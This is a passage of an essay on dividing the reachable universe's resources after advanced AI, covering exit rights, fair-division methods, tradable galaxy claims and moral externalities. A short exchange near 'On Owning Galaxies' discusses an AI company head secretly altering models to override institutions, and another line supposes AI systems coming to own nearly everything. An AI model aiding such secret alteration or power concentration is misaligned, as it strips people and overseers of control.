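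Yampolskiy allows people to visit one another's universes or share one, which means accepting a less exact fit with their own wishes, and says they need a "divorce" option. Suppose Anna and Ben would each value a private universe at 100. In a shared one, each gets 80 from the surroundings, and Anna values Ben's real company at 30 while Ben values hers at 10. Sharing is worth 110 to Anna but only 90 to Ben, so Ben leaves and Anna is left with a private universe worth 100. She can have a simulated Ben who stays, but she wanted the real one. No division of resources can give someone the company of a person who doesn't want to stay.

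He also suggests that users should probably forget that they are in a simulation, because people who know that nobody around them is real may suffer psychologically. But someone who has forgotten the outside world cannot ask to return to it, and so is in Fatima's position, or in Meliha's if the simulation fits badly. Yampolskiy's proposal for measuring how well a universe suits its user could partly remedy this. He would collect users' opinions while they are outside watching a recording of themselves, and after they have tried other universes. If the AI woke users regularly to ask them, they could also decide whether to go back in.

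### Digital minds and distant communities

Some of the users in Yampolskiy's proposal would be emulations, software copies of human minds. He lists as advantages that such minds are easy to modify, back up and reset to an earlier state of memory, and that several copies of a person from different ages could live in separate universes. The same features would make a right to leave easy to defeat, because whoever controls the computer could reset a mind to a point before it asked to leave, every time it asked. Leaving would also require another computer to run the mind and a way to send it there. If the transfer worked by copying, the original would still be running in the old community unless someone deleted it.

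A designer could go further and build minds that never want to leave. Nozick excluded this from his thought experiment by stipulation, forbidding people to imagine contented slaves. If people could actually build minds, preventing this would require a real ban and inspectors who could distinguish preferences that someone installed from those a mind came to hold in some other way. Human parents also shape their children's preferences, but much less reliably.

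Distance also makes it hard to move between communities. Suppose someone hears of an attractive community 1,000 light-years away. The news is at least 1,000 years old, and the journey takes at least another 1,000 years, so the traveller arrives in a society at least 2,000 years older than the one they heard about. For a community in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, the gap would be at least about 5 million years. Some galaxies are so distant that the expansion of the universe makes them permanently unreachable, even at the speed of light.

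A right to leave would be worth little if people had to travel between galaxies to use it, so they would need alternatives nearby. This limits any plan that gives whole galaxies to single sets of values. If total utilitarians receive a galaxy and run all of it by their own principles, a dissenter born there has nowhere to go, even if communities in other galaxies would suit her. Reserving one per cent of each galaxy for people who want to live differently would help, and groups for whom value grows in proportion to resources would lose only one per cent of it. The original parties would have to include the reserve in their first agreement, because later generations may be too far away to ask for it.

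## Deciding who gets how much

Before the original parties could reserve part of each galaxy for dissenters, they would have to agree on how much each of them gets. A resource partition lets conservationists and welfarists stop arguing about whether wild nature has value of its own, but they then have to argue about how many valleys each side gets. This second argument is easier in one way, because people can split a quantity in half. But it can also revive the old dispute, since welfarists may hold, for example, that the animals deserve shares too.

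### Cut-and-choose

Mathematicians and economists who study fair division use two main tests. A division is proportional if each of *n* parties gets at least 1/*n* of the total value, as that party measures it. It is envy-free if no party would rather have someone else's share. The tests are equivalent for two parties, since anyone who has at least half has no reason to envy the other, but a division among three can be proportional without being envy-free. Someone who values the shares at 35, 50 and 15 percent of the total and gets the first has more than a third, but still envies whoever got the second.

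The best-known method for two parties is cut-and-choose, in which one party divides the resources into two shares and the other picks. Suppose the conservationists value a wetland at 70 and a grassland at 30, while the welfarists value them at 30 and 70. If the conservationists cut and know nothing about the welfarists' valuations, they protect themselves by making two shares that they value at 50 each. One share is five-sevenths of the wetland, and the other is the rest of the wetland and all of the grassland. The welfarists take the second, which they value at about 79.

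If the conservationists do know the welfarists' tastes, they can offer slightly more than five-sevenths of the grassland as one share and keep the rest. The welfarists value that share at just over 50, so they take it, and the conservationists end up with about 79. Both divisions pass both tests, so the tests don't show which one the parties should prefer.

Envy is much harder to avoid when there are more parties. In 2016, the computer scientists Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie published the first envy-free method that works for any number of parties and has a fixed limit on the number of steps, but the limit is astronomically large.

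### Dworkin's auction

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed an auction, a method that does not depend on who cuts. In *What is Equality?* (1981), he imagined shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island who agree that nobody has a prior claim to anything there. Each gets the same number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer proposes prices for everything on the island and adjusts them until every item has exactly one buyer and nobody wants to change their bids. No one then envies anyone else's purchases, because everyone could have bought those things instead.

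Dworkin explained why equal bundles are not enough. An official could trade everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, then hand out identical bundles. Nobody would envy anyone else's bundle, but a person who hates both would have a fair complaint. An auction lets each person's tastes affect which goods are offered and at what prices.

In the example above, suppose each side has 100 shells. If the wetland and the grassland cost 100 each, the conservationists buy the wetland, the welfarists buy the grassland, and each side gets 70. Now suppose the conservationists start with 150 shells and the welfarists with 50. The wetland then costs 140 and the grassland 60, and the conservationists can afford the whole wetland and a sixth of the grassland.

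| Method | Conservationists | Welfarists |
|---|---|---|
| Conservationists cut without knowing the other side's tastes | 50 | 79 |
| Conservationists cut, knowing them | 79 | 50 |
| Auction, 100 shells each | 70 | 70 |
| Auction, 150 shells against 50 | 75 | 58 |

Even the last division passes both tests. The welfarists get more than half the value by their own measure, and they would not swap shares with the conservationists. The conservationists started with three times as much money, but the two groups' tastes differ enough to hide this. An auction therefore needs a separate justification for how much each party has to spend. Dworkin's was that the survivors are equals with no earlier claims. That describes unclaimed galaxies fairly well, but people born after the auction never receive any shells to bid with.

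### Equal shares for whom?

Parties who accept an auction can still disagree about who gets the shells. Suppose 80 conservationists own 40% of the wealth and would have a 30% chance of winning a fight against 20 welfarists.

| Basis for shares | Conservationists | Welfarists | How to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | 80% | 20% | Add members |
| Equal per value system | 50% | 50% | Split into sects |
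| Present wealth | 40% | 60% | Acquire assets before the division |
| Bargaining power | 30% | 70% | Arm, or threaten to do damage |

If each person gets an equal share, nobody has to judge anyone's values, but a small group gets little even if it cares far more about the outcome. Equal shares per value system protect minorities, but one person with unusual values could claim as much as a religion with a billion followers. Someone must also decide where one value system ends and another begins. If the welfarists declare that those who care about birds and those who care about mammals hold different values, there are three systems instead of two, and the welfarists get two-thirds of the resources instead of half.

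If resources were divided in proportion to present wealth, the rich would give up nothing, so they would have less reason to block the division. *If stars were given out today* calculates that each dollar of wealth would bring its owner about 4.4 million stars in the part of the universe that people could ever affect, but that one star in the Milky Way would take about $4,500. Elon Musk, who had $432 billion at the end of 2024, would get about 100 million stars in the Milky Way. The 39.5% of people with less than $10,000 each hold 0.5% of the world's wealth, so on average they would get about one-eightieth of an equal share.

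If people know such a division is coming, they have a reason to get rich quickly by any means. They may take reckless risks, or oppose safety measures that would delay their gains until after wealth is counted.

Parties that can't agree on another basis for dividing resources fall back on bargaining power. This is wasteful because they use up resources building that power. Suppose two parties each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning some of what they have. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total burned. A party that burns *a* while its rival burns *b* ends up with 0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*) galaxies. If each burns the amount that is best for it given what the other burns, each burns a quarter of a galaxy and ends up with 0.75. Had they split the second galaxy evenly, each would have had 1. Ten equal contestants, if all had enough to burn,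 would together burn resources worth 90% of what they were competing for.

Parties can avoid some of this waste if they agree early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to share resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. If each has an even chance of controlling everything and values each additional share of resources less than the last, both prefer a guaranteed half. But a country with secret evidence that it will win has reason to refuse, and its refusal may alarm the other. The agreement must also hold after both find out who would have won.

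### Copies and children

People who can copy themselves can easily exploit any rule that divides resources by headcount. Suppose two groups, each with 100 people, share 200 units of territory, one per person. One group then copies itself until it has 300 members. If an authority divides the territory equally again, each of the 400 people gets half a unit, so the larger group now has 150 units and the other group has 50. The second group can get back to 100 units by also growing to 300, but then everyone has only a third of a unit. A group that cares about how much territory it holds does better by copying itself, whatever the other group does.

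If the shares are fixed at the start, the enlarged group still has 100 units, or a third of a unit per member, and the other group loses nothing. This removes the incentive to grow at a neighbour's expense. It also leaves some people with less because of a decision others made before they existed.

Foresight Institute's *10. ITERATE THE GAME* argues that growth will push most activity towards subsistence, because whatever uses resources most efficiently will make up most of what happens. It adds that subsistence doesn't have to involve suffering, and that people who choose not to expand can stay in pockets of plenty. Under fixed shares, the group that stayed at 100 people lives in such a pocket, and it needs protection from a neighbour with three times its population.

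One compromise is to fix the shares but require anyone who creates a person to provide a minimum endowment. With a minimum of half a unit, the first group could grow to at most 200. To enforce this, inspectors would have to count the minds inside other people's computers.

Another suggestion is to count all copies of a person as one holder. But copies begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences, and a group could edit each one slightly to make it a new person. The group could also have many children and raise them to share its aims. Denying those children shares would punish them for their parents' plan, but giving them full shares would let the plan succeed.

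### When every group wants everything

Even an undisputed division can leave everyone dissatisfied. The case for abundance in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* does not cover groups with linear returns, which value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. Suppose ten such groups each want to use all matter in a different way. Equal shares give each group 10% of what it considers the best possible future. If the total grows a thousandfold, each group gets a thousand times as much but still only 10% of what is now possible. The division is proportional and envy-free, but it does not give the groups enough.

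An auction can't improve on this if the groups value every galaxy in the same proportions. Each group would be just as content with a lottery in which one group wins everything.

Scarcity also gives planners a reason to base shares on how much each group wants. Suppose one group is satisfied with 100 units out of 1,000, and another always wants more. An equal split leaves the first group with 400 units it hardly values. A planner who wanted the highest total utility would give the second group 900, but every group would then have a reason to claim that its wants have no limit.

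Dividing resources equally and then allowing trade does not rely on what people say they want. The satisfied group can sell its spare 400 units if the other group has something to offer in return. Once everyone is rich, the buyers may have little that the sellers still want apart from resources close to home. The outcome then depends heavily on which trades the rules allow.

### Tradable claims to space

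Peterson, Miller and Duettmann proposed an early version of such a scheme in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They expected that once AI surpassed people at everything, owners of capital would earn extraordinary returns, while human skills would have little or no economic value, leaving people without capital with nothing to sell. They suggested that the least disruptive answer might be a one-time, gradual distribution of tradable rights to unowned resources in space, which would make everyone an owner without requiring governments to take anything from anyone.

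The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains a similar idea. The project presents this July 2026 scenario as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the proposal would also make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance discuss what happens to the galaxies.

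Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main scenario because they worried that discussing which auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

Under the epilogue's scheme, everyone alive gets a claim worth, on average, about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two of its roughly 20 billion Milky Way-sized galaxies. Owners may not practise slavery or torture in their territory. They may sell their claims for assets on Earth, even though the wealthy would then end up controlling much of space. Everyone else would still be rich by the standards of 2026.

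One possible variation would give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. Another would make people wait before they can sell. A third would distribute 10% of resources immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. The supplement warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide their shares, they will spend the crucial years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risks.

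Rewarding altruism is the easiest of these to game, since people who want a galaxy can do good deeds until the galaxies are allocated and then stop. It also brings back the original dispute, because people with different values disagree about what counts as altruism. Welfarists would regard someone who spent years giving contraceptives to wild deer as an altruist, while conservationists might think the same person had damaged nature.

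Responding to comments on *AI 2040*, one of its writers said that people should in practice leave most of these questions to AI systems competent enough in philosophy to answer them. The epilogue was meant to give a concrete example of a possible answer. The writer conceded that such competence may be very hard to achieve and may not come by default.

### Would a sale make inequality permanent?

Critics of the epilogue object that tradable claims could make one decade's distribution of wealth permanent. People who own a lot when AI arrives can buy galaxies from people who own little, and the sellers' descendants can never earn enough to buy the galaxies back.

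The critics add that resources in space affect how long people live, as well as how luxuriously. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and minds need energy to keep running. On this view, someone with one galaxy will die about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. Rich countries today have ended famine, but some of their poor still die because they can't afford medicine or housing. The critics expect milder forms of poverty to keep killing people similarly.

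The scale of these lifespans weakens the argument somewhat. The Sun will release about 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime. A mind that used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, could run on that energy for more than 10³⁴ years if it could capture and store all of it. Even someone with a claim to only one star could live for an unimaginably long time. The inequality matters most to people who think that each further year is worth as much as the last, or who want to fill their galaxies with other happy minds. It also matters if the rich can use their galaxies to take more from everyone else.

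LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends property rights and free contract by arguing that Karl Marx was wrong to expect industrial capitalism to drive down wages and concentrate power. Wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, inequality is lower, and political power is more widely spread, which LawAI credits to the liberal institutions of the early industrial countries. But those countries needed workers, who could strike, vote and move to better jobs. If Peterson and colleagues are right that human skills will lose their value, owners will have much less reason to share, so how they behaved in the industrial age is weak evidence of what they will do.

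Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that most people would sell their claims, because everyone would receive one at once and all the money on Earth might not be enough to persuade more than a minority. But if the world's assets are worth $500 trillion at today's prices, buyers who spent a tenth of that on four billion claims, half the total, could pay $12,500 for each. That is more than the current wealth of each person in the poorest two-fifths of the world's population.

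In Plan A, however, sellers would not be poor. Alexander describes a citizen's dividend, a regular payment to everyone, that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The buyers would be richer too, but nobody would have to sell a galaxy to pay for food or medicine. Most sellers would be people who had little use for a galaxy.

### Shares that nobody can sell

The critics' first remedy is to make the claims inalienable, so that holders may not sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. The law already forbids people to sell their organs or sell themselves into slavery, and Americans can't assign their Social Security benefits to someone else. The critics think almost everyone would find some use for a share, if only to mine it and send the output home.

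A complete ban would sacrifice a lot of value, because it would block the trades that give each side the resources it wants most. In the *Stratified Utopia* example, each side would get 50.5 from an even split under a ban, compared with 100 through trade.

The parties could limit a ban on sales to part of each claim. If a tenth of every holding were inalienable, each side would keep 5% of the region it cares less about, and both would reach 95. This would prevent anyone from selling everything, but would lose about a twentieth of the value that free trade makes possible. The parties could also let people exchange space for space but not for money or property on Earth. That would still allow most sorting while preventing people from using today's wealth to buy galaxies.

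People may also find ways around a ban. A holder could keep the title to a galaxy and accept payment for letting someone else decide what happens there. To prevent this, an official would have to distinguish a disguised sale from an ordinary contract to hire a manager.

### The Russian vouchers

The critics compare tradable claims with the vouchers that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s. They say ordinary Russians sold their stakes in state companies cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The programme ran from late 1992 to mid-1994. Each citizen could get a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, then exchange it for shares, put it in a fund or sell it. Many people sold because inflation was very high and they needed cash.

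Economic studies support the critics' account of the outcome more than their account of its cause. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who advised on or helped run the programme, describe in *Privatizing Russia* (1993) how its rules favoured insiders. Most companies chose an option that let their own workers and managers buy 51% of the shares on easy terms, which left outsiders with vouchers to compete for the rest.

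In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova blame weak law for what happened next. Managers and controlling shareholders could strip a company of its assets, and small shareholders had no effective way to stop them, so a share was worth little even to someone who kept it.

The government transferred many of the most valuable stakes outside the voucher system. In the "loans for shares" deals of 1995, it handed stakes in large oil and metal companies to well-connected banks through auctions that outsiders had little chance of winning. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky, in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005), found that 22 business owners controlled about two-fifths of sales in the industries surveyed.

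Banning the sale of vouchers would probably not have prevented this. In the same period, Czechs received voucher points that they could not legally sell. They placed most of these points in investment funds, and some fund managers looted the companies they controlled. Russians also sold during an economic collapse, whereas people in Plan A would sell while receiving a large income. The comparison is a better argument for strong courts and protection against fraud than for a ban on trade. Someone who holds one claim in a galaxy run by a majority owner would need the same protection as a small shareholder in a Russian oil company.

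### Leaving most of it for later

The second remedy is to divide resources in stages. The critics suggest allocating only those within 1,000 light-years of Earth now and leaving each further shell of the same thickness to a future competition or civic process. The first sphere contains well under 1% of the stars in the Milky Way, so even if political pressure forced its division by present wealth, nearly all resources would remain unallocated.

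Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also favours delaying decisions about space and making any new arrangements explicitly temporary. If the first round goes badly, people can change the rules for the second, which they can't do after a single permanent grant. Waiting also loses little of the reachable universe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that cosmic expansion puts about one part in five billion of it out of range each year, which comes to about one part in five million over a thousand years.

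The larger danger is that someone takes the unallocated resources during a delay. Forethought warns that a country or company that seized unowned resources in the solar system could use them to make a temporary technological lead permanent. A delay therefore needs a ban on early claims and someone able to enforce it.

Dividing later rounds by population also rewards population growth. Suppose two groups start out equal, and one grows by 1% a year while the other stays the same size. After a century, the growing group has 2.7 times as many members and gets 73% of that round. After a millennium, it has about 21,000 times as many and gets more than 99.99%. The parties could prevent this by fixing each group's fraction of every future round at the start, but then the first agreement would settle the whole division and postpone only the delivery.

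A compromise would fix the allocation in some rounds and leave it open in others. Holders could count on a minimum, and people not yet born would have something left to decide. The parties would still need a rule for who may vote in the open rounds, and a group that expects to grow will want a different rule from a group that does not.

### Would anyone respect the titles?

All these schemes assume that ownership will still mean something. Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) rejects the idea that people will soon trade shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies, and attributes that idea to a lack of imagination. *Dos Capital* asks why anyone would respect unlimited private property on the scale of galaxies when property is not secure in the long run even on Earth. It adds that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will earn the best returns and eventually own nearly everything.

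Alexander gives further reasons for doubt in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. AI might kill everyone, or change society so much that ordinary property relations lose all meaning. Well-aligned superintelligences might also decide to level out human inequalities, either at once or after letting the wealthy enjoy their status for a generation or two.

In the discussion below *On Owning Galaxies*, one commenter defended the assumption that existing institutions could hold. They argued that the head of an AI company who wanted to override those institutions would have to change the company's models secretly and risk prison, when obeying the law would bring a fortune. Another replied that secrecy might be unnecessary, citing Stalin, who took over the Soviet Union largely by putting loyal people in key positions. Senior staff who owed everything to the company's head might similarly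 go along with the plan.

It is reasonable to plan for property rights surviving, even if that is unlikely, because a careless division of galaxies may then be impossible to undo. If property rights fail, a careful division will have achieved little. The division also affects whether they survive, because people are more likely to defend titles they consider fair. If a few buyers acquired all the galaxies for less than 1% of the world's assets, whoever held power a thousand years later could declare the sale unjust and take the galaxies back. Equal initial shares would make that harder to justify, but distance makes any theft hard to punish. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that neighbouring galaxies might not learn of a conquest for millions of years.

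## Harms across borders and objections to how others live

Owners with secure titles can still affect one another. If the conservationists' wolves cross into the welfarists' valley and kill deer there, the welfarists suffer a physical externality, as they would from dirty water, an infectious disease or a stray missile. The welfarists may also mind that wolves kill deer on the conservationists' land. This is a moral externality, because nothing crosses the border and the welfarists' loss comes entirely from their values. A fence would keep the wolves out of the welfarists' valley but would not protect the deer on the conservationists' land.

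### Bargaining over physical harm

Most economists once agreed that a government should tax polluters, make them pay for the damage, or move them elsewhere. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that harm is reciprocal. He described a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Protecting the doctor would harm the confectioner, so a court has to decide which harm is more serious.

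Coase also imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 a year to keep only two, so by keeping the third he gives up $3 he could have had. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

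Sometimes the victim can avoid the harm more cheaply. In another of Coase's examples, a field yields $12 of crops and costs $10 to farm, and cattle destroy $3 of the crop. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, the farmer still earns $2. But if the rancher pays him $2.50 to leave the field empty, both are 50 cents better off.

Medema (2020) gives a careful modern statement of the Coase theorem. If people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient use of resources no matter who holds the rights at first. They will reach the same use regardless of who starts with the rights only under further conditions, including that lack of money does not limit what people can offer.

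That condition matters for the two valleys. Suppose the wolves' visits cost the welfarists 30, and fencing the wolves in would cost the conservationists 25. If the welfarists have a right to a valley without wolves, the conservationists will build the fence, because they would have to pay at least 30 for permission to let the wolves roam. If the conservationists have a right to let their wolves roam, the welfarists must pay at least 25 for a fence. If they have only 20, the wolves keep coming. Krier adds that people often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to get it, so the first allocation of rights tends to last even when bargaining is easy. He regards that allocation as a collective choice about values that AI negotiators cannot make for people.

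Bargaining also has to take little time and money, and it rarely does when many people are involved. If a factory needs the consent of 100 households, and each has an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.6%. Coase thought that government regulation might do better in such cases, as with smoke over a city. He also warned that regulation can cost more than the harm it prevents, and that doing nothing is sometimes best. Software agents may greatly reduce the time and money that bargaining takes on Earth, but exchanging an offer and a reply with another galaxy would still take millions of years.

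Bargaining is unsuitable for some physical harms. Krier accepts that nobody can negotiate with a person who intends to release a pathogen, and that a state must forbid such acts. A group whose weapons test has a 1% chance of killing its neighbours cannot compensate them if it does. If the welfarists altered their wolves' genes to stop them hunting and the change spread next door, no payment would bring back the conservationists' wolves. A partition therefore needs rules against catastrophic and irreversible harm before any trading starts. People with very different values can accept most of these rules, since being killed would frustrate almost any aim.

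### The prude, the lewd and the book

Agreement is harder to find when people object to what others do at home. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with trivial examples of choices a person should be free to make even if most of the community would prefer otherwise, such as having pink walls or sleeping on their belly. Sen showed that even a very weak version of this freedom can conflict with the Pareto principle, under which a society should prefer one outcome to another whenever everyone in it does.

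His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude thinks the book will do less damage in his own hands than in Lewd's. Lewd would enjoy the book, but, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen put it in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), "his desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption". Now let each man decide about his own reading, and respect any preference they share:

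- Prude decides whether he reads the book or nobody does. He prefers nobody, so "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it".
- Lewd decides whether he reads the book or nobody does. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it".
- Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so "Prude reads it" beats "Lewd reads it".

These comparisons form a circle. Whichever outcome a planner picks, one of the others beats it.

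The problem does not depend on there being only one book. Suppose Ann has the right to decide between outcomes *w* and *x*, and Ben between *y* and *z*. From best to worst, Ann ranks the outcomes *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, and Ben ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*. Then *w* beats *x* by Ann's right, *x* beats *y* because both prefer it, *y* beats *z* by Ben's right, and *z* beats *w* because both prefer it, so every outcome loses to another. If Ann and Ben both had the right to decide between the same two outcomes, they could disagree, and no rule could respect both rights. So no rule can work for every possible set of preferences, follow unanimous preferences, and give even two people one protected choice each.

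In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, List (2004) found that a version of the theorem also holds for republican freedom, the idea that people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to language models trained on human feedback, with an example in which two people rank possible answers about whether a political party is fascist.

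For the two valleys, the theorem means that protecting each group's control of its own land can conflict with doing what both groups prefer. Suppose each group values getting its way in its own valley at 1 and in the other group's valley at 2. If each runs its valley by its own principles, both get 1. But if the conservationists manage the animals in their valley and the welfarists leave theirs wild, both get 2. Both groups would prefer this to the ordinary partition, even though each would be running its own land in a way it thinks is wrong.

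If the groups care about particular places, they can swap valleys. Each then gets 2 and still runs its own land as it likes. A swap does not help if each group minds what the other does no matter where it happens, because after the move each would care most about the valley it had given up.

### Waivers, contracts and nosy preferences

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive a right when using it would backfire. If Prude insists on his right not to read the book, Lewd can use his own right to read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude does better to waive his right and read the book himself. This breaks the circle, but Lewd gets his favourite outcome only because Prude would be upset if Lewd read the book. A group that could win concessions in the same way would have a reason to plan things its neighbours hate.

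The two men could also sign a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. This violates nobody's rights, since both agree. But once they have signed, Prude would still rather not read the book, and Lewd would still rather read it. To enforce the contract, the state would have to check what each man reads at home, which is the kind of intrusion that private domains are supposed to prevent.

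Contracts over land are easier to check than contracts over how someone treats the minds in a privately owned computer. Suppose each group promises to run its valley by the other's principles. If both keep the promise, each gets 2. If only one secretly goes back to its own principles, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1, as under the ordinary partition. This contract might hold because inspectors can count the wolves in each valley.

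Another reply is to ignore preferences about other people's lives. Dworkin called these external preferences and argued that counting them lets some people's views of how others should live override the others' equal standing. If we count only each man's wishes about his own reading, Lewd reads the book, Prude does not, and the circle disappears. The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude a narrower class, antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) contains the related result that, if people are not paternalistic towards one another, the changes Mill's liberal principle supports are exactly the Pareto improvements.

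But deciding which preferences to ignore is a ruling on values. Welfarists want the deer in the conservationists' valley to stop suffering, which is a preference about someone else's domain, as is an abolitionist's objection to a neighbour who keeps slaves. A rule that discards every such preference makes partition look successful by definition. Harsanyi's narrower rule would discard malice and keep compassion, but then the welfarists' concern for the deer still counts. The conservationists see this concern as meddling, while the welfarists see it as compassion for victims, and anyone who decides between these descriptions has settled much of the original dispute.

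The opposite policy is to protect choices only when they do not affect anyone else's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, called this version of liberalism an "empty box". It would protect a person's freedom only when nobody objected and protection was therefore unnecessary.

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle cannot be a universal rule. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, contrasts this with the view of the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who keep the principle and would give up whatever conflicts with it. For people dividing resources, Sen's view looks more practical. They can give each group control of its share, allow any contract the groups can keep, and accept that both may sometimes end up with 1 when they could have had 2, which seems a small loss compared with having to inspect every home.

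### When each side abhors what the other does

Dividing resources loses much more value when moral externalities are large. Suppose two groups, A and B, divide one unit of resources. Each gains 1 per unit that it uses and loses 2 per unit that the other uses.

| Use of resources | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses anything | 0 | 0 |
| Each uses half | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A uses half, B leaves its half unused | 0.5 | −1 |
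| A uses everything | 1 | −2 |

If each group uses its half, it gains 0.5 from its own use and loses 1 from the other's. Both would be better off if neither used its half. Yet each gains by using its half whatever the other does, so without a binding agreement both will use theirs.

No other division would leave both groups better off. If each group loses *k* per unit that the other uses, a group comes out ahead only if its share of the total is larger than *k*/(1 + *k*). Both can come out ahead only if *k* is less than 1. When *k* is 2, each would need more than two-thirds of the total. Growth increases the losses, because a thousandfold increase in resources turns a loss of 0.5 each into a loss of 500 each. Paretotopia depends on abundance giving nearly everyone more of what they want, but in this case it also gives both groups more of what they abhor.

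The dispute over wild animals could take this form in space. Conservationists might want to fill lifeless planets with forests, including predators and parasites, and welfarists might regard each new forest as a catastrophe. Welfarists might settle planets with animals redesigned to live without pain or fear, which conservationists could regard as a desecration of nature. Defenders of dividing the cosmos answer that such conflicts are rare, because people who care most about suffering in the wild usually care about very large numbers and would accept a wild Earth in return for distant galaxies. This reply is good as long as conservationists don't want to spread wilderness beyond Earth.

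Keeping the groups ignorant of each other would help only people who are upset by what they hear. To a welfarist who cares about the deer themselves, their deaths are just as bad when nobody reports them.

A better remedy is for each group to give up whatever offends the other most. The conservationists might fill their planets with plants and insects but no mammals. Suppose each group's less offensive use of its share is worth 0.8 per unit to itself and −0.1 per unit to the other. An equal division then gives each group 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35, which is better than leaving everything unused. This works only if the less offensive use still gives each group most of what it wanted.

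### How people judge a stranger's kidney sale

Some evidence on moral externalities comes from *Paying for Kidneys* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019), which surveyed 2,666 US residents about whether the law should allow payments to kidney donors. Almost every country bans these payments. The economist Alvin Roth calls such exchanges repugnant transactions, meaning that the parties want to make them but other people think the law should forbid them.

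The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight hypothetical systems. Donors would receive $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in another form such as tuition vouchers, from a public agency or the patient. Participants then chose between that system and the current ban under five assumptions about how many transplants the system would produce each year, from 19,000 (roughly the number at the time) to 38,000 (enough for everyone who needed one).

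About 21% opposed payment and 46% supported it at every level of transplant gain, from none to enough to end the shortage. Another 18% opposed payment at first but supported it when the gain was large enough. Overall support rose from 57% with no extra transplants to about 70% when supply met demand.

Support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid, mainly because participants thought it unfair for access to a kidney to depend on wealth. Paying donors in cash rather than another form, or paying them $100,000 rather than $30,000, made little difference.

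The researchers also tested whether people would give up money for their views. They offered participants an extra dollar for authorising a one-dollar donation to a foundation that supports compensating donors. Only 21% of those who always opposed payment agreed, compared with 43% of the others. But most of the others also refused, so refusal is not a clear sign of moral opposition.

The objection to patients paying is the most encouraging result for neighbours who abhor each other's practices, because it suggests that a community could offend fewer outsiders by having a public agency pay donors. The 21% are harder to satisfy, because they rejected a benefit to thousands of patients, not just to themselves. However, participants were judging a possible law for their own country, so the experiment did not measure how many would object if another country, or a settlement in another galaxy,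 paid its donors.

### Rules that apply everywhere

Most proposals for dividing resources forbid a few things in every territory. The epilogue of *AI 2040*, for example, bans slavery and torture. A ban on slavery can block voluntary contracts as well as forced enslavement, since someone might agree to become a slave in return for money for their family. In *Coercion contract and the limits of the market*, Basu (2007) looks for cases in which a government may override free contracts on Paretian grounds alone, without appealing to rights or duties. Such a case can arise when many people sign the same kind of contract. If one worker sells the right to quit, other workers may not be affected, but if thousands do, employers may stop hiring anyone who refuses, which leaves people who never wanted to sell that right worse off.

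Critics of *AI 2040* doubt that bans on slavery and torture are enough. In 2026, one worried that an agreement between the United States and China could give a dictator permanent and arbitrary power over as many as 10⁵² future people as China settled its share of space. The critic found this frightening even if those people's lives were good on balance. A ruler who obeyed both bans could still censor the news, forbid opposition and imprison dissidents.

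A defender of the scenario answered a similar objection about religious fanatics by saying that the agreement could include exit rights, and that settlers would be unlikely to keep the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years, or even a few hundred. The defender added that live-and-let-live had worked better than religious war. Another participant replied that believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, and that this might spread as people competed to show their devotion. The defender then suggested banning permanent commitments by people who do not understand what they are giving up. Someone would have to judge whether they understood, much as someone has to write the compulsory class in Archipelago.

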